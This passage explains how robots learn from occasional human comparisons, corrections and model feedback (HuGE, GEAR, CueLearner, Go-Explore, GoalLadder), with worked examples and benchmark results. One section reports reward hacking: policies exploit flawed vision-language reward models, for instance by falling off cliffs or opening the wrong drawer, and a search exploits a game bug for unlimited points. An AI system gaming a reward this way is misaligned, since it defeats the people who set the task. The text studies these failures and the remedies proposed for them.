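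On a physical robot hand with nine joints, DDL learned to turn a valve by 180 degrees from camera images. Training took eight hours of practice and ten clicks from a person, who made all ten in the first four hours. The result was comparable to that of training on a hand-designed reward.

DDL only partly separates guidance from the training objective. The person has no influence on the distances, but their click decides which state the policy is rewarded for approaching. If they pick the spot against the wall, the policy trains to reach it until they pick another state. The robot also depends on them to move the goal forward, and when nobody answers, it keeps exploring around the last state someone chose.

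### How HuGE works

HuGE replaces the single chosen state with a model that can score every state the robot has visited. It also trains the policy on all the states the robot reaches, instead of rewarding it for approaching the state people currently favour.

Each cycle begins with a target g from the set of goals the robot should eventually be able to reach. The goal selector then helps pick a *breadcrumb state*, a place the robot has already visited and will explore from.

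The comparison question shows the two states in blue and red and the goal in green. A grey button lets the person skip the question if they can't decide. If nobody answers within 30 seconds, training continues without an answer. In the tests with real people, the system requested 20 answers after every 50 trajectories.

The goal selector gives each state s a score f(s, g), where lower means closer to the goal. Let s₊ be the state the person picked and s₋ the other one. The loss for that answer is

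L = −log [ e^(−f(s₊, g)) / (e^(−f(s₊, g)) + e^(−f(s₋, g))) ].

This is the Bradley–Terry loss from before. If g_b stands for a possible breadcrumb state, the robot picks it with probability

p(g_b) = e^(−αf(g_b, g)) / Σ e^(−αf(g′, g)),

where the sum runs over all the visited states g′. The number α, the *inverse temperature*, sets how strongly the choice follows the goal selector. At zero, every visited state is equally likely.

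Torne and colleagues print the minus signs in the sampling rule but, as mentioned earlier, not in the loss. If a programmer copied both formulas and took the first state to be the one the person picked, the robot would prefer the places that people judged farthest from the goal. The loss above follows Balsells and colleagues, whose system GEAR (Guided Exploration for Autonomous Reinforcement learning) extends HuGE and uses minus signs in both formulas. (Their printed version has a slip of its own, a missing logarithm in one term.)

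Next, the robot returns to the start and tries to walk to the breadcrumb state, using its current goal-conditioned policy. It stops when it arrives or gets stuck. A program can detect either case from the robot's coordinates. When the robot works from camera images, a small classifier trained on its own trajectories predicts whether two images show places only a few steps apart. The robot then takes a fixed number of random actions from wherever it stopped, which is the only step in the cycle where it deliberately tries something new.

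The rest is the relabelling and supervised fitting described earlier. The system then requests more comparisons, updates the goal selector and starts again. The policy update doesn't wait for the comparisons and would be the same without them.

Learning from scratch can take too long on a physical robot, so Torne and colleagues also let people supply a few demonstrations, which the policy begins by imitating. The same demonstrations can train the goal selector, because a later state in a demonstration is usually closer to the goal than an earlier one. A demonstration with 20 steps contains 21 states and gives 210 comparisons that nobody has to label. Some of those comparisons will be wrong if the person took a detour or backed out of a dead end.

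### One cycle with five visited places

On the ten-by-ten grid from before, the robot starts at (8, 2) and the target is at (8, 8). One door leads west from (6, 3) to (5, 3), and another leads north from (3, 5) to (3, 6). To keep the numbers small, the example uses only five of the places the robot has visited and sets α to 1. Several people have overlooked the wall beneath the target, so the spot at (8, 5) has a better score than it should.

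| Visited place | Score | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|
| (8, 2), the start | 3.0 | 5.8% |
| (8, 5), against the wall beneath the target | 1.5 | 26.0% |
| (6, 3), next to the first door | 2.5 | 9.6% |
| (4, 3), in the bottom left room | 2.0 | 15.8% |
| (3, 5), just below the second door | 1.0 | 42.9% |

For example, e^(−1.0) is 0.368 and the five exponentials add up to 0.858, so (3, 5) is chosen with probability 0.368/0.858, or 42.9%. A uniform choice would have given it 20%.

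Say the draw picks (3, 5). The robot walks there from the start in five moves, through (7, 3), (6, 3), (5, 3) and (4, 4). It then takes three random steps, which happen to go north through the door to (3, 6), northeast to (4, 7) and west to (3, 7). The robot has entered the top left room for the first time.

The trajectory has nine states, so relabelling gives 36 examples, none of which contains a score or a click. In 21 of them, the goal is one of the three new places. One example pairs the start with the goal (3, 7) and the action northwest, the robot's first move. Another pairs (3, 5) with the goal (3, 6) and the action north. Training on these examples makes the robot more likely to get through the second door when it next heads for the top left room.

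Now a person compares (3, 7) with the spot against the wall, which has a score of 1.5. Nobody has judged (3, 7) before, but the network gives it a score of 1.2 based on similar places. The predicted probability that the person picks (3, 7) is 1 / (1 + e^(1.2 − 1.5)), or 57%. If they pick it, a gradient step of size one lowers its score to 0.77 and raises the wall spot's score to 1.93. (This treats each score as a separate number. In a real network, one answer also shifts the scores of similar places.) With six places to choose from, the robot now goes to (3, 7) with probability 37% and to the wall spot with probability 12%. The last door is only a few steps from (3, 7).

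If the person clicks on the wall instead, the chance of going there rises to 33% and the chance of going to (3, 7) is only 14%. The robot will waste more of its next episodes beneath the target, but the 36 examples and the loss that trains the policy on them stay the same.

### Where human input enters

People's comparisons never appear in HuGE's policy loss, but people still influence the process in several other places.

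| Part of HuGE | Source | Human input |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Goals that people specify | Yes |
| Goal selector | Comparisons between states | Yes |
| Breadcrumb state | Random draw weighted by the goal selector | Indirect |
| Walk to the breadcrumb state | Current policy | None at this step |
| Exploration from there | Random actions | None |
| Relabelled goals and actions | States reached and actions taken | None at this step |
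| Policy loss | Fit to the relabelled examples | None |
| Optional pretraining | Demonstrations | Yes, and the policy imitates them directly |

The choice of target matters most, because hindsight relabelling can train the robot to reach any place it has visited but can't determine which place is worth reaching. Someone has to choose (8, 8) and decide how close counts as arriving. If they choose badly, the robot will learn to reach the wrong place reliably. HuGE doesn't use people's comparisons to define success, but a person still has to define it. This is easier when the goal is a position on a floor plan than when it is a clean table, since a table can be clean in many ways.

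Comparisons can also contain more of the designers' knowledge than they appear to. In one test, a robot arm in a simulated kitchen had to open a sliding cabinet, a microwave and a hinged cabinet. Before answering, the volunteers received a list of these three steps and watched a video of a successful attempt, which helped them judge which of two images was closer to the goal.

When people provide demonstrations, guidance is not fully separate from policy training, because the policy trains directly on the demonstrator's actions, including any mistakes that later experience has to correct. Even without demonstrations, people's clicks affect which places the robot visits and therefore which examples it collects, so the claim that the policy is "unbiased" needs some qualification.

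HuGE also needs a person or mechanism to return the robot to the start after each episode. GEAR removes this requirement by having the robot alternate between heading for the target and heading back to the start. When the robot picks its next intermediate goal, a place that people rate highly may be out of reach from its current position. GEAR therefore estimates how common each pair of current state and possible goal is in the robot's past data, and discards the pairs that are too rare. It applies people's scores only to the remaining goals, and explores at random if there are none. Balsells and colleagues note that using past data to estimate what the robot can reach is valid only for a limited class of physical systems.

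### CueLearner: guidance about how to change an action

In HuGE, people give guidance about places. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) returns to guidance about actions, but uses corrections instead of approval or disapproval. The trainer looks at an action and says in which direction to change it, such as "more to the left". This is easier than giving the exact angle, and it gives the agent more information than "bad" would.

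A neural network learns to predict these corrections from the state and a proposed action. The agent adds the network's small change to the action, feeds the result back into the network, and repeats this until the changes become very small or it reaches a limit. In the navigation task, each label stands for a turn of 20 degrees. If the agent proposes a heading 60 degrees too far to the right, an accurate network will turn it left by 20 degrees three times and then stop changing it. To prepare the network for many possible mistakes, the trainer labels random actions before reinforcement learning begins.

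During training, the corrections apply only in every second episode and stop entirely after a set number of episodes. In the other episodes, the agent follows its own choices. All the experience goes into the same store, and an off-policy algorithm learns from it using the task reward. The corrections therefore affect which actions the agent tries, but it learns the value of those actions from the reward. As in Knox and Stone's work, this requires a task reward, but the reward can be very sparse.

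Schiavi and colleagues tested this on a simplified billiards game, where the agent scored a point for each ball it pocketed, and on a four-legged robot that had to reach a goal without hitting anything. In billiards, 500 to 1,000 corrections cut the number of training steps by about a third. The same improvement took five times as many good-or-bad labels. The robot made little progress without guidance, but it learned with 350 to 500 corrections or nearly ten times as many good-or-bad labels.

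Demonstrations did even better on the walking task, where 50 to 100 labelled actions were enough. Schiavi and colleagues think this was because heading toward the goal usually worked. A scripted rule that did that without human help performed about as well as the demonstrations. Human guidance was more useful in billiards, where the corresponding rule of hitting the closest ball did worse than the learned corrections.

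Programs supplied the labels in these comparisons. In a final test, the researchers gave 500 corrections themselves in less than 40 minutes by choosing between "already optimal", "clockwise" and "counterclockwise". They trained a policy in simulation with this guidance and ran it on a physical robot, which got through several obstacle courses with few collisions. This shows that people can provide enough corrections in a reasonable time, but the test had no comparison group, so it did not measure how much the human labels helped.

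CueLearner can also keep the correction network on after training, to adapt a finished policy to a new situation. When Schiavi and colleagues rotated the walking robot's distance sensor by 15 degrees, its success rate fell from 93% to 72%, and a network trained on 500 corrections raised it to 82%. In another test, the corrections made the robot pass obstacles on whichever side the trainer preferred. In this mode, the agent's actions depend directly on the learned corrections, so the trainer's mistakes can affect its behaviour even if the original policy never learned from them.

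## The case for exploring without human guides

HuGE and CueLearner need much less human input than a full demonstration, but a person still has to provide it. Other methods explore without human guidance, either by sending the agent to the places it has visited least or by getting guidance from a pretrained model.

### Go-Explore

*Go-Explore* (2019) introduced a search method that needs no human answers, and *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) developed it further. The second paper attributes the failures of earlier novelty-seeking agents to two problems. The first is *detachment*. Suppose the four-rooms robot gets a bonus for unfamiliar places. It uses up the bonus near one door, moves to a far corner where some is left, and by the time it finishes there, its policy no longer leads back to the door. The second problem, *derailment*, comes from mixing random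 actions into the journey. If one action in ten is random, the robot completes a 30-move route without a random action only 4% of the time.

Go-Explore avoids detachment by keeping an archive of the states it has visited. It groups similar states into *cells*. In Atari games, for example, it shrinks each frame to a coarse greyscale image and puts frames that then look the same in the same cell. For each cell, it stores the best trajectory that has reached it so far.

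In each cycle, the program picks a cell, returns to it and then explores, which avoids derailment. *TopoExplore* (2026), an extension, gives the rule for picking a cell. A cell's score is mainly a sum of terms like w(1/(v + ε))^p, where v counts how often the agent has chosen or seen the cell, w and p are fixed weights, and ε is a small constant. If p is ½, such a term is about five times as large for a cell with v = 4 as for one with v = 100. Apart from a few game-specific extras, the rule doesn't refer to the goal.

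The program returns to a cell by restoring a saved copy of the simulator. It then takes up to 100 random actions, usually repeating the previous one, and adds any new cells to the archive. HuGE runs the same cycle, except that people's comparisons influence which place it returns to, and the robot has to move there itself.

The search produces action sequences that work only under the exact conditions in which they were found. To get a usable policy, Ecoffet and colleagues start an agent near the end of a successful trajectory and train it on the game's own score, without the novelty scores. Once the agent does about as well as the trajectory did from that point, they move the starting point back a little, and repeat this until the agent can play from the beginning.

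Go-Explore's final policies beat the average human score on all eleven difficult Atari games tested. On Montezuma's Revenge they scored 43,791, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method. In a simulated robotics task, an arm had to put an object on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. An agent with a novelty bonus never succeeded in a billion frames. Go-Explore found solutions for all four shelves in a fiftieth as many frames, and 99% of the resulting policies were reliable.

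### Search without a policy

*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) replaces the archive with a population of game copies. Its method, GowU (Go-With-Uncertainty), measures novelty with two neural networks. One is random and never trained, and the other learns to predict the first one's output. The prediction error is large for unfamiliar images and shrinks as they become familiar.

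On Montezuma's Revenge, GowU runs four groups of 32 copies. Each copy picks a random action and mostly sticks to it for 5 to 15 steps. If a copy loses a life, it restarts from the position of the group's current winner, the surviving copy with the highest score. Ties go to the copy with the largest prediction error, a measure of novelty, and because points are rare, this usually determines the winner. After 10 to 20 rounds, the whole group moves to the winner's position. If every copy dies, each goes back to an earlier checkpoint and tries again. When Mhammedi and Cohan picked winners at random instead, the search never finished the first level.

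No policy learns anything during the search. A second phase then trains one by working backward from the saved states, as in Go-Explore.

| Game | Go-Explore, final policy | GowU, search | GowU, final policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 43,791 | 98,249 | 196,312 |
| Pitfall | 6,954 | 54,440 | 101,972 |
| Venture | 2,281 | 5,012 | 6,436 |

GowU also searched under harder conditions, because the game sometimes repeated the previous action instead of taking the new one. Its final policies, which used camera images as input, succeeded at least 95% of the time on three tasks with a simulated robot hand and one with a four-legged robot in a maze.

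Both methods rely on restoring a simulator to an earlier state, which nobody can do with a physical robot. Ecoffet and colleagues built a version that instead returns to the state by following a goal-conditioned policy, and it still beat previous methods on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall. They describe this as less efficient, though, because the agent has to take every step back itself.

The novelty-based searches also relied on human input. For the hand tasks, Mhammedi and Cohan added a reward for first touching the right object and treated losing contact as death. They switched off Pitfall's timer during the search, and they wrote a detector to block a bug in Montezuma's Revenge that let the search earn unlimited points by trading in the same reappearing key. These interventions are small compared with designing a full reward, but each required someone who understood the task.

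### The cost of irrelevant places

One objection to exploring without human guides is that most new places are useless. Torne and colleagues compared HuGE with novelty search in the four rooms. Suppose the top-left room also opened onto a corridor with 50 offices. A novelty search would explore every office, while a person with a floor plan could rule them all out at once. A screen flickering with random images would be worse than an office, because it could keep GowU's prediction error high indefinitely.

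Lu, Hu and Clune (2024), in *Intelligent Go-Explore*, measured part of this drawback in BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions. When their system kept every new state instead of having a language model discard the dull ones, the archive grew to about eight times the size, and success on one task fell from 84% to 64%. Ecoffet and colleagues' results also suggest that knowing what matters helps. Their final score on Montezuma's Revenge rose from 43,791 to about 1.7 million when they defined the cells by room, position, level and keys, which is also a form of human guidance, given once before the search begins.

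One argument for exploring without human guides is that wasted steps hardly matter if they take little enough time and computing power. GowU's search of Montezuma's Revenge used 400 million frames, or about 77 days of play at normal speed, but took under 11 hours on 128 processor cores and one specialised chip.

Training the policy afterwards usually takes more frames than the search. Each Montezuma policy learned from ten searches totaling 4 billion frames, followed by 15 to 20 billion frames of training. Even perfect human guidance that eliminated the search would save only about a fifth of the total, and about 3% for the task of hammering a nail. In the maze, however, ten searches took roughly 100 million frames and training took a median of 119 million, so guidance could save nearly half.

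This reply works only where simulation is fast and accurate. A robot that practises in a real kitchen can't get 77 days of practice in an afternoon, so a few human clicks that keep it out of the offices help a great deal.

### Asking a model instead of a person

Lu and colleagues keep Go-Explore's archive but have GPT-4 make the decisions. GPT-4 picks the most promising state from a numbered list of saved states, chooses the actions to try from there, and decides which new states are worth keeping. Lu and colleagues present this as a replacement for HuGE's human guides.

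With only 250 steps per task, the system solved 84% of the hardest BabyAI tasks, in which the agent has to put one object next to another. Ordinary Go-Explore solved 4%, though it was designed for budgets of millions of steps. Choosing starting states at random cut the system's success rate from 84% to 48%, and choosing actions at random cut it to 24%. In a text-based cooking game, random starting states cut success from 92% to 76%, and random actions cut it to 0%. The choice of actions therefore mattered more than the choice of starting states, and the human guides in HuGE help only with starting states.

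"Promising" is also vague. Lu and colleagues' instructions define it as likely to lead to a solution or to more novel states, but a state that leads to one may not lead to the other. *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2025), which proposes its own selection method, calls the criterion ill-defined. But a bad choice wastes only some steps, because the environment still determines whether the agent has succeeded.

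Zakharov and Whiteson (2025), in *GoalLadder*, use a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to guide a robot from an instruction such as "open the drawer". The method repeats four steps:

1. The robot collects an episode with its current policy.
2. The model compares sampled images from the episode with the best goal image so far. Any that look closer to the instruction join a list of at most ten candidates.
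3. The model compares pairs of candidates, and each answer updates their ratings.
4. The robot trains to approach the image with the highest rating.

The ratings work like those in chess. If two candidates have ratings e₁ and e₂, the first should win with probability

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((e₂ − e₁)/C)),

which is the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale. After each comparison, the first candidate's rating changes by T(S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. (The paper lists −1 for a win, which would push winners down.) With the usual chess values of C = 400 and T = 32, suppose the better image has a rating of 1,700 and the other 1,500. A correct answer raises the better image by 8 points, and a wrong one lowers it by 24. If the model is right 80% of the time, the better image still gains about 1.3 points per comparison on average, until it leads by about 240. As with people's clicks,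 occasional mistakes wash out but consistent ones do not.

Across seven simulated tasks, GoalLadder averaged about 95% success, compared with 45% for the best competing method, which used the same number of queries to train a reward model. The robot-arm tasks took about 4,500 queries each. These results come from only three runs per task, and the method assumes that a single image can show whether the task is done.

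Like dynamical distance learning, GoalLadder includes guidance in the training objective. The robot's reward is minus the distance between its current image and the top-rated one, as measured by a network that compresses images.

### False positives in model-supplied rewards

In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that agents trained with rewards from vision-language models often did worse than agents with only a novelty bonus. Some of these rewards were false positives, meaning they were given for something that isn't success. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the model rewarded agents for falling off cliffs. It scored how closely the behaviour matched the instruction, and this score stayed high when the researchers reversed the behaviour or left out half of it.

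They also tested each kind of error separately. Removing some correct rewards did less harm than adding small rewards in the wrong places. Their remedy, BiMI, gives a reward only once and only above a strict threshold, then reduces it by the fraction of the time the reward model has recently marked that instruction as fulfilled. If that was 30% of the time, a reward of 1 becomes 0.7. The table gives the scores for one of their two reward models.

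| Reward added to the task's own | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty bonus only | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Vision-language reward only | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Both | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| Both, with BiMI | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

BiMI made the model's reward useful in Montezuma's Revenge and roughly harmless in Minigrid, a grid world. In Crafter, a survival game, agents still did much better without that reward.

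More recent models make similar mistakes. *RoboReward* (2026) describes a robotics model that gave the top score to a robot still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it was meant to place it. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy trained only on a model's reward earned increasing reward without ever completing the task. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robots from scratch on 40 tasks, also using only a model's reward. The robots reached 50% success on 7 tasks with GPT-5 as the judge and on 5 with Gemini 3 Pro. Most failures combined high predicted progress with low real success. A model trained specifically to judge progress, partly on flawed attempts, raised the number of tasks reaching 50% success to 24. It still missed brief events and objects hidden from the camera, which a person beside the robot might notice.

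Training with a learned reward model can raise a robot's success rate while also making a particular mistake more common. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a reward model called Robometer to train a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of several. Success rose by 10 percentage points, but the robot also opened the wrong drawer 11 points more often. Training on the simulator's own record of success instead raised success by 14 points and left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged. On a physical robot, the policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24% of trials, compared with 8% before training.

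Training can make both successes and wrong-drawer attempts more common. Before training, 17% of attempts succeeded, with an average score of 0.64, and 14% opened the wrong drawer, with an average of 0.61. The rest mostly achieved little and averaged about 0.18. Training that maximises reward while staying close to the original policy multiplies each outcome's frequency by an exponential of its score, then rescales the frequencies to total 100%. If the factor is e^(2 × score) and every attempt gets its group's average, successes rise to 30% and wrong-drawer attempts to 23%, both at the expense of the remaining attempts. An outcome can therefore become more common without scoring higher than success, as long as it scores above the average.

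Luo and colleagues therefore recommend testing the reward model before training. The test uses a labelled batch of the untrained robot's attempts, and the reward model fails if wrong-object attempts score higher than the attempts they could replace. The test gave the right answer in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of those predictions in advance. It takes 120 to 512 labelled attempts, compared with 5,040 attempts in a single training run. A simulator can often supply the labels, but for a physical robot a person has to watch the videos. In simulation, they could also repair the reward without labels by putting every object the instruction didn't mention back in its place before scoring the images.

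## What robot experiments show about cheap and occasional guidance

In HuGE's main experiments, a program replaces the person who would judge which of two states is closer to the goal. Torne and colleagues gave the program a formula for each task that measures a state's distance from the goal, and it picks the state with the smaller distance. This made it practical to test many methods on many tasks, but the simulated annotator makes only the mistakes that the researchers build in.

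### Six simulated tasks

Two of the tasks involve navigation, one in the four rooms and one in a larger maze. The other four use robot arms. One arm pushes a puck around two walls, and another opens the three doors in the simulated kitchen. A third stacks three blocks in a set order in one task and, in another called Bandu, builds a small castle from four blocks of different shapes. Episodes range from 10 steps for stacking to 250 for the maze.

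Each method ran four times on each task, with different random seeds. The table gives the average final distance from the goal. Each task has its own units, and tasks with several stages add a penalty for every unfinished stage, so the numbers are comparable only within a row. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a widely used on-policy algorithm. Its dense reward comes from the same formula used to answer HuGE's questions.

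| Task | HuGE | Reward learned from comparisons | DDL | Relabelling alone | PPO, success reward | PPO, dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 1.15 | 1.45 | 0.05 |
| Maze | 0.8 | 18.5 | 8.5 | 29.6 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| Puck pushing | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Kitchen | 0.67 | 3.43 | 11.28 | 11.72 | 7.63 | 2.84 |
| Block stacking | 0.0 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 4.1 | 6.7 | 6.6 |
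| Bandu | 0.36 | 12.54 | 12.63 | 12.87 | 12.75 | 12.75 |

HuGE's lead was clearest in block stacking and Bandu, where no other method in the table came close to finishing. It also did best in puck pushing and the kitchen, though the kitchen results for PPO with the dense reward varied widely between runs (mean 2.84, standard deviation 2.72). PPO with the dense reward did better than HuGE in the maze and nearly as well in the four rooms.

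The dense reward was probably unusually helpful for navigation. In the four rooms, the formula gives a distance of about 1.6 from the start to the target, although the centres of neighbouring rooms are only about 0.5 apart. The formula must therefore measure distance along the walkable route, so a robot that keeps reducing this distance will go through the doors. Writing such a formula requires a map, and an engineer would hope to avoid needing one by asking people for guidance. It also means the simulated annotator always took the walls into account.

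The comparison with learned rewards is not fully direct, because HuGE fits its policy to relabelled examples while the learned-reward method uses PPO. In block stacking, PPO did about as badly with the exact formula behind the labels (6.6) as with a reward learned from those labels (6.5), so errors in the learned reward can't be the main reason it failed. A better test would train the same kind of learner twice, once with the labels used in its reward and once with the labels used only to steer exploration.

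Relabelling alone ended far from the goal in all six tasks, so HuGE's advantage must come from how it collects data. Part of that advantage might come from returning to visited places before exploring, even without answers to guide the choice. To check this, Torne and colleagues tested a form of novelty search that returns to rarely visited places and then explores at random, but only in the four rooms, as they note on the project's website. It ended 0.13 from the target on average, compared with 0.02 for HuGE, and its results varied a lot between runs. We therefore can't tell from the benchmark how much the answers contributed in the other five tasks.

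An illustration with nine rooms suggests why human answers should matter more as the space grows. Novelty search reached the target room but also explored every other room. HuGE mostly kept to the side of the building that led to the target, and relabelling alone never reached the target.

With only four runs per task, the results are also noisy. A version of HuGE that is always given the best place to explore from should be an upper limit on performance, but it ended farther from the goal than ordinary HuGE in the kitchen (1.06 compared with 0.67) and in Bandu (1.00 compared with 0.36). These differences are probably due to chance. HuGE's lead over the other methods in stacking and Bandu is many times larger.

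### Replacing the program with people

Torne and colleagues then repeated the kitchen task with real people. They recruited 109 unpaid volunteers in 13 countries, all acquaintances of the project's collaborators. The researchers suggested that each person answer 30 questions, which took less than two minutes on average. The volunteers gave 2,678 labels, about 25 each. At that speed, all the labeling took less than three hours of work.

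The robot learned better from people's labels than from the program's. Torne and colleagues suggest that people's answers contained more information than the simple formula. In the kitchen, the formula measures only how far the arm is from the next door and how far that door is from its target position. A person looking at two pictures may notice other signs of progress.

The researchers also ran the task with four annotators, who gave a total of 1,670 labels, or more than 400 each. The robot guided by the larger crowd did better than this one too, which suggests that mixing answers from many people does no harm. But the crowd also gave 60% more labels, so the comparison doesn't show that a variety of annotators helps. In smaller tests, people also guided the robot in the four rooms (660 labels) and in the puck-pushing task (2,780 labels).

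These volunteers were not robotics experts, but they weren't a random sample of the public. About 72% lived in the United States or Spain, nearly half were between 18 and 24, and 39% had a graduate or professional degree. They also knew someone connected with the project, which may have made them more careful than paid strangers.

### HuGE on a physical robot

Torne and colleagues report that the 109 volunteers labelled the simulated kitchen and that a single annotator guided the robot in each physical test. MIT News, the university's press office, instead reported in its 2023 article *New method uses crowdsourced feedback to help train robots* that the volunteers supplied the data for the physical tests.

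The robot was a LoCoBot, a small wheeled machine with an arm. It worked from 64-by-64-pixel camera images. In one test, it learned to pick up socks and put them down in the right places. In the other, it learned to draw the letter U on a magnetic drawing board.

| Test | Demonstrations | Labels | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving socks | 5 | about 130 | 20 hours (main text) or about 30 hours (appendix) |
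| Drawing a U | 5 | 150 | about 6 hours |

The paper gives two different training times for the sock task and doesn't explain the difference, but the annotator had little to do in either case. They gave 130 labels over about a day of robot practice, an average of one every 9 to 14 minutes. If they answered as fast as the volunteers, the labeling took less than nine minutes in total.

Drawing was harder to explore because mistakes stay on the board. A robot in the four rooms can still reach the target after a detour, but a robot that draws a stray line can't get a clean U in that episode. The researchers therefore allowed only a few random steps at a time and extended the robot's range slowly. They had no formula for a good U, so two people scored the finished drawings from 0 to 10 to measure progress. These scores were not used in training.

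Besides providing the clicks, someone had to give five demonstrations for each task, build a mechanism that pulled the socks back to their corners, and write a script that made the arm erase the board. Torne and colleagues describe no physical run without the clicks, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the clicks rather than from the demonstrations and practice.

Simulated tests provide a little evidence on this question. In the four rooms, imitating two or five demonstrations wasn't enough to reach the target reliably, because small errors took the robot into places the demonstrations didn't cover. Further training with HuGE fixed this. In Bandu, imitating five demonstrations ended 4.21 from the goal, and adding HuGE reduced the distance to 1.87. But HuGE without any demonstrations did better still, at 0.36. Demonstrations usually shorten training, but they don't always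 improve the final policy.

### How often to ask

An engineer who uses HuGE must decide how often to ask for labels. Torne and colleagues tested this in the four rooms with simulated labels, asking after every episode or every 15, 100 or 500 episodes. When they asked less often, the robot needed fewer labels in total but took more steps to succeed.

Frequent questions require more labels because many of them are about places the robot already knows well. But if the questions are rare, the robot may explore for a long time with outdated scores. For example, it may enter a new room just after a batch of questions and have to wait hundreds of episodes before anyone compares that room with the others.

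Whether it matters more to save labels or episodes depends on where the robot learns. Suppose a robot succeeds after 600 episodes when people answer five questions every 15 episodes, and after 1,000 when they answer five every 100. The second schedule uses 50 labels instead of 200, which saves about ten minutes of clicking, but it takes 400 more episodes. If an episode takes a minute on a physical robot, that is almost seven extra hours. A fast simulator might run the same episodes in moments. Torne and colleagues therefore recommend frequent questions for physical robots and rarer ones for simulations.

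They also varied the number of questions in each batch. Batches of 5, 20 and 100 led to success after a similar number of robot steps, while a single question per batch was much worse. So about five labels per batch were enough, compared with the 20 per batch they requested in the tests with people. Another test helps explain why so few were enough. After a handful of comparisons between places all over the floor, the goal selector usually identified which of two new places was closer to the target, even if they were near each other.

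This may not carry over to harder tasks. In the four rooms, the goal selector has to learn a score for only two coordinates, and the simulated answers were correct. A robot that works from kitchen images or is guided by people who disagree might need larger batches.

HuGE, which learns a goal selector, also needed fewer labels than DDL, in which the robot explores from the exact state a person picks. It needed 40% fewer with questions every 15 or 100 episodes, and 59% fewer with questions every 500 episodes. HuGE can apply old answers to new places, whereas DDL needs a person to pick another state.

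DDL also failed more often as questions became rarer, in two of four runs with questions every 100 episodes and three of four with questions every 500. If the label counts include only successful runs, the 59% figure compares HuGE with a single DDL run. The failures are better evidence for the goal selector than the percentage is, because they suggest that DDL may not learn the task at all when people answer rarely.

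### GEAR: learning without resets

In all of these tests, the robot was reset to its starting point after every episode. GEAR avoids these resets by having the robot travel back and forth between the start and the target. Balsells and colleagues, a team that includes most of HuGE's creators, trained a single goal-conditioned policy for both directions.

GEAR filters out places the robot has rarely reached from its current position, even if people rate them highly. The policy learns by imitating past trajectories, so it should be fairly good at trips that appear often in those trajectories.

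Suppose the robot in the four-rooms grid has stopped at the tempting spot (8, 5), against the wall beneath the target. The table uses the scores from the earlier example, after a person preferred (3, 7) to the wall. The trip counts are made up, and the filter requires at least five trips.

| Possible goal | Score | Past trips from (8, 5) | Chance without the filter | Chance with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
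| (8, 2), the start | 3.0 | 9 | 4.5% | 18.6% |
| (6, 3), next to the first door | 2.5 | 12 | 7.5% | 30.7% |
| (4, 3), in the bottom left room | 2.0 | 6 | 12.3% | 50.6% |
| (3, 5), just below the second door | 1.0 | 2 | 33.5% | 0 |
| (3, 7), in the top left room | 0.77 | 0 | 42.2% | 0 |

Without the filter, the robot picks one of the last two places about three-quarters of the time and will probably get stuck on the way. With the filter, it usually goes to the bottom left room first. GEAR picks a new intermediate goal every few steps, so once the robot is there, it can choose the second door if it has often gone from that room to the door. If no goal passes the filter, the robot takes random actions, which may lead it to a more familiar place.

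The filter adds a threshold that someone has to choose. Balsells and colleagues tried 1, 5, 10 and 20 in the four rooms, and 5 worked best. A low threshold lets in places that the robot once reached by luck, while a high one leaves it too few places to choose from. Picking a new goal every 5 or 10 steps worked better than every step or every 20. The robot also did better when it started with more random data, because this widened the set of trips it could make.

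Balsells and colleagues tested GEAR in the four rooms and in three other simulated tasks: driving a robot around a furnished home, pushing a puck, and opening and closing a microwave. A program again supplied the labels, and they ran each method four times. GEAR learned all four tasks. They report that the other methods, including HuGE, failed to solve most of them. In the puck task, GEAR's robot reached a much larger share of its chosen goals than HuGE's did, even though HuGE's robot had a whole episode to reach each goal and GEAR's had only five steps.

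This supports the filter more than it counts against HuGE, which wasn't designed to run without resets. People comparing two pictures couldn't easily do the filter's job, because the pictures don't show which trips the robot has practised.

### A paid crowd

In a stricter test of GEAR, Balsells and colleagues hired strangers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to guide a simulated robot in the four rooms. Each person answered 12 questions in about two minutes for $0.50. Four of the questions had known answers, and the researchers rejected anyone who did worse on these than one wrong answer and one "I don't know". Of the 78 people, 66 passed, and they gave 445 usable labels.

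Paying the 66 people $0.50 each cost $33, or about 7 cents per usable label. That is around ten times what Christiano and colleagues estimated per comparison in 2017, partly because a third of the questions were used only to check the annotators. The total is still small because the robot needed few labels.

The researchers compared this crowd with three other sources of labels: 29 people from their institution, mostly experts in computer science or robotics, who gave 752 labels; a single expert, who gave 341; and a single non-expert, who gave 327. The robot learned to reach the target with labels from each of these sources. The result is less general because the screening removed about 15% of the paid workers before their answers could affect the robot.

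Paid workers also guided two physical robots. A TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, learned to drive between opposite corners of a living room using 453 labels from 40 people over eight hours. A Franka robot arm learned to push a bowl across a table using 200 labels from 22 people in one hour. Each robot began with about ten demonstrations, and both improved during training.

The frequency of "occasional" guidance varied widely across robot experiments. The annotator in HuGE's sock test answered one question every 9 to 14 minutes. The TurtleBot received about one label a minute, and the Franka arm received one every 18 seconds. A crowd can keep up the Franka arm's pace without tiring anyone, but a single person would have had little time for anything else.

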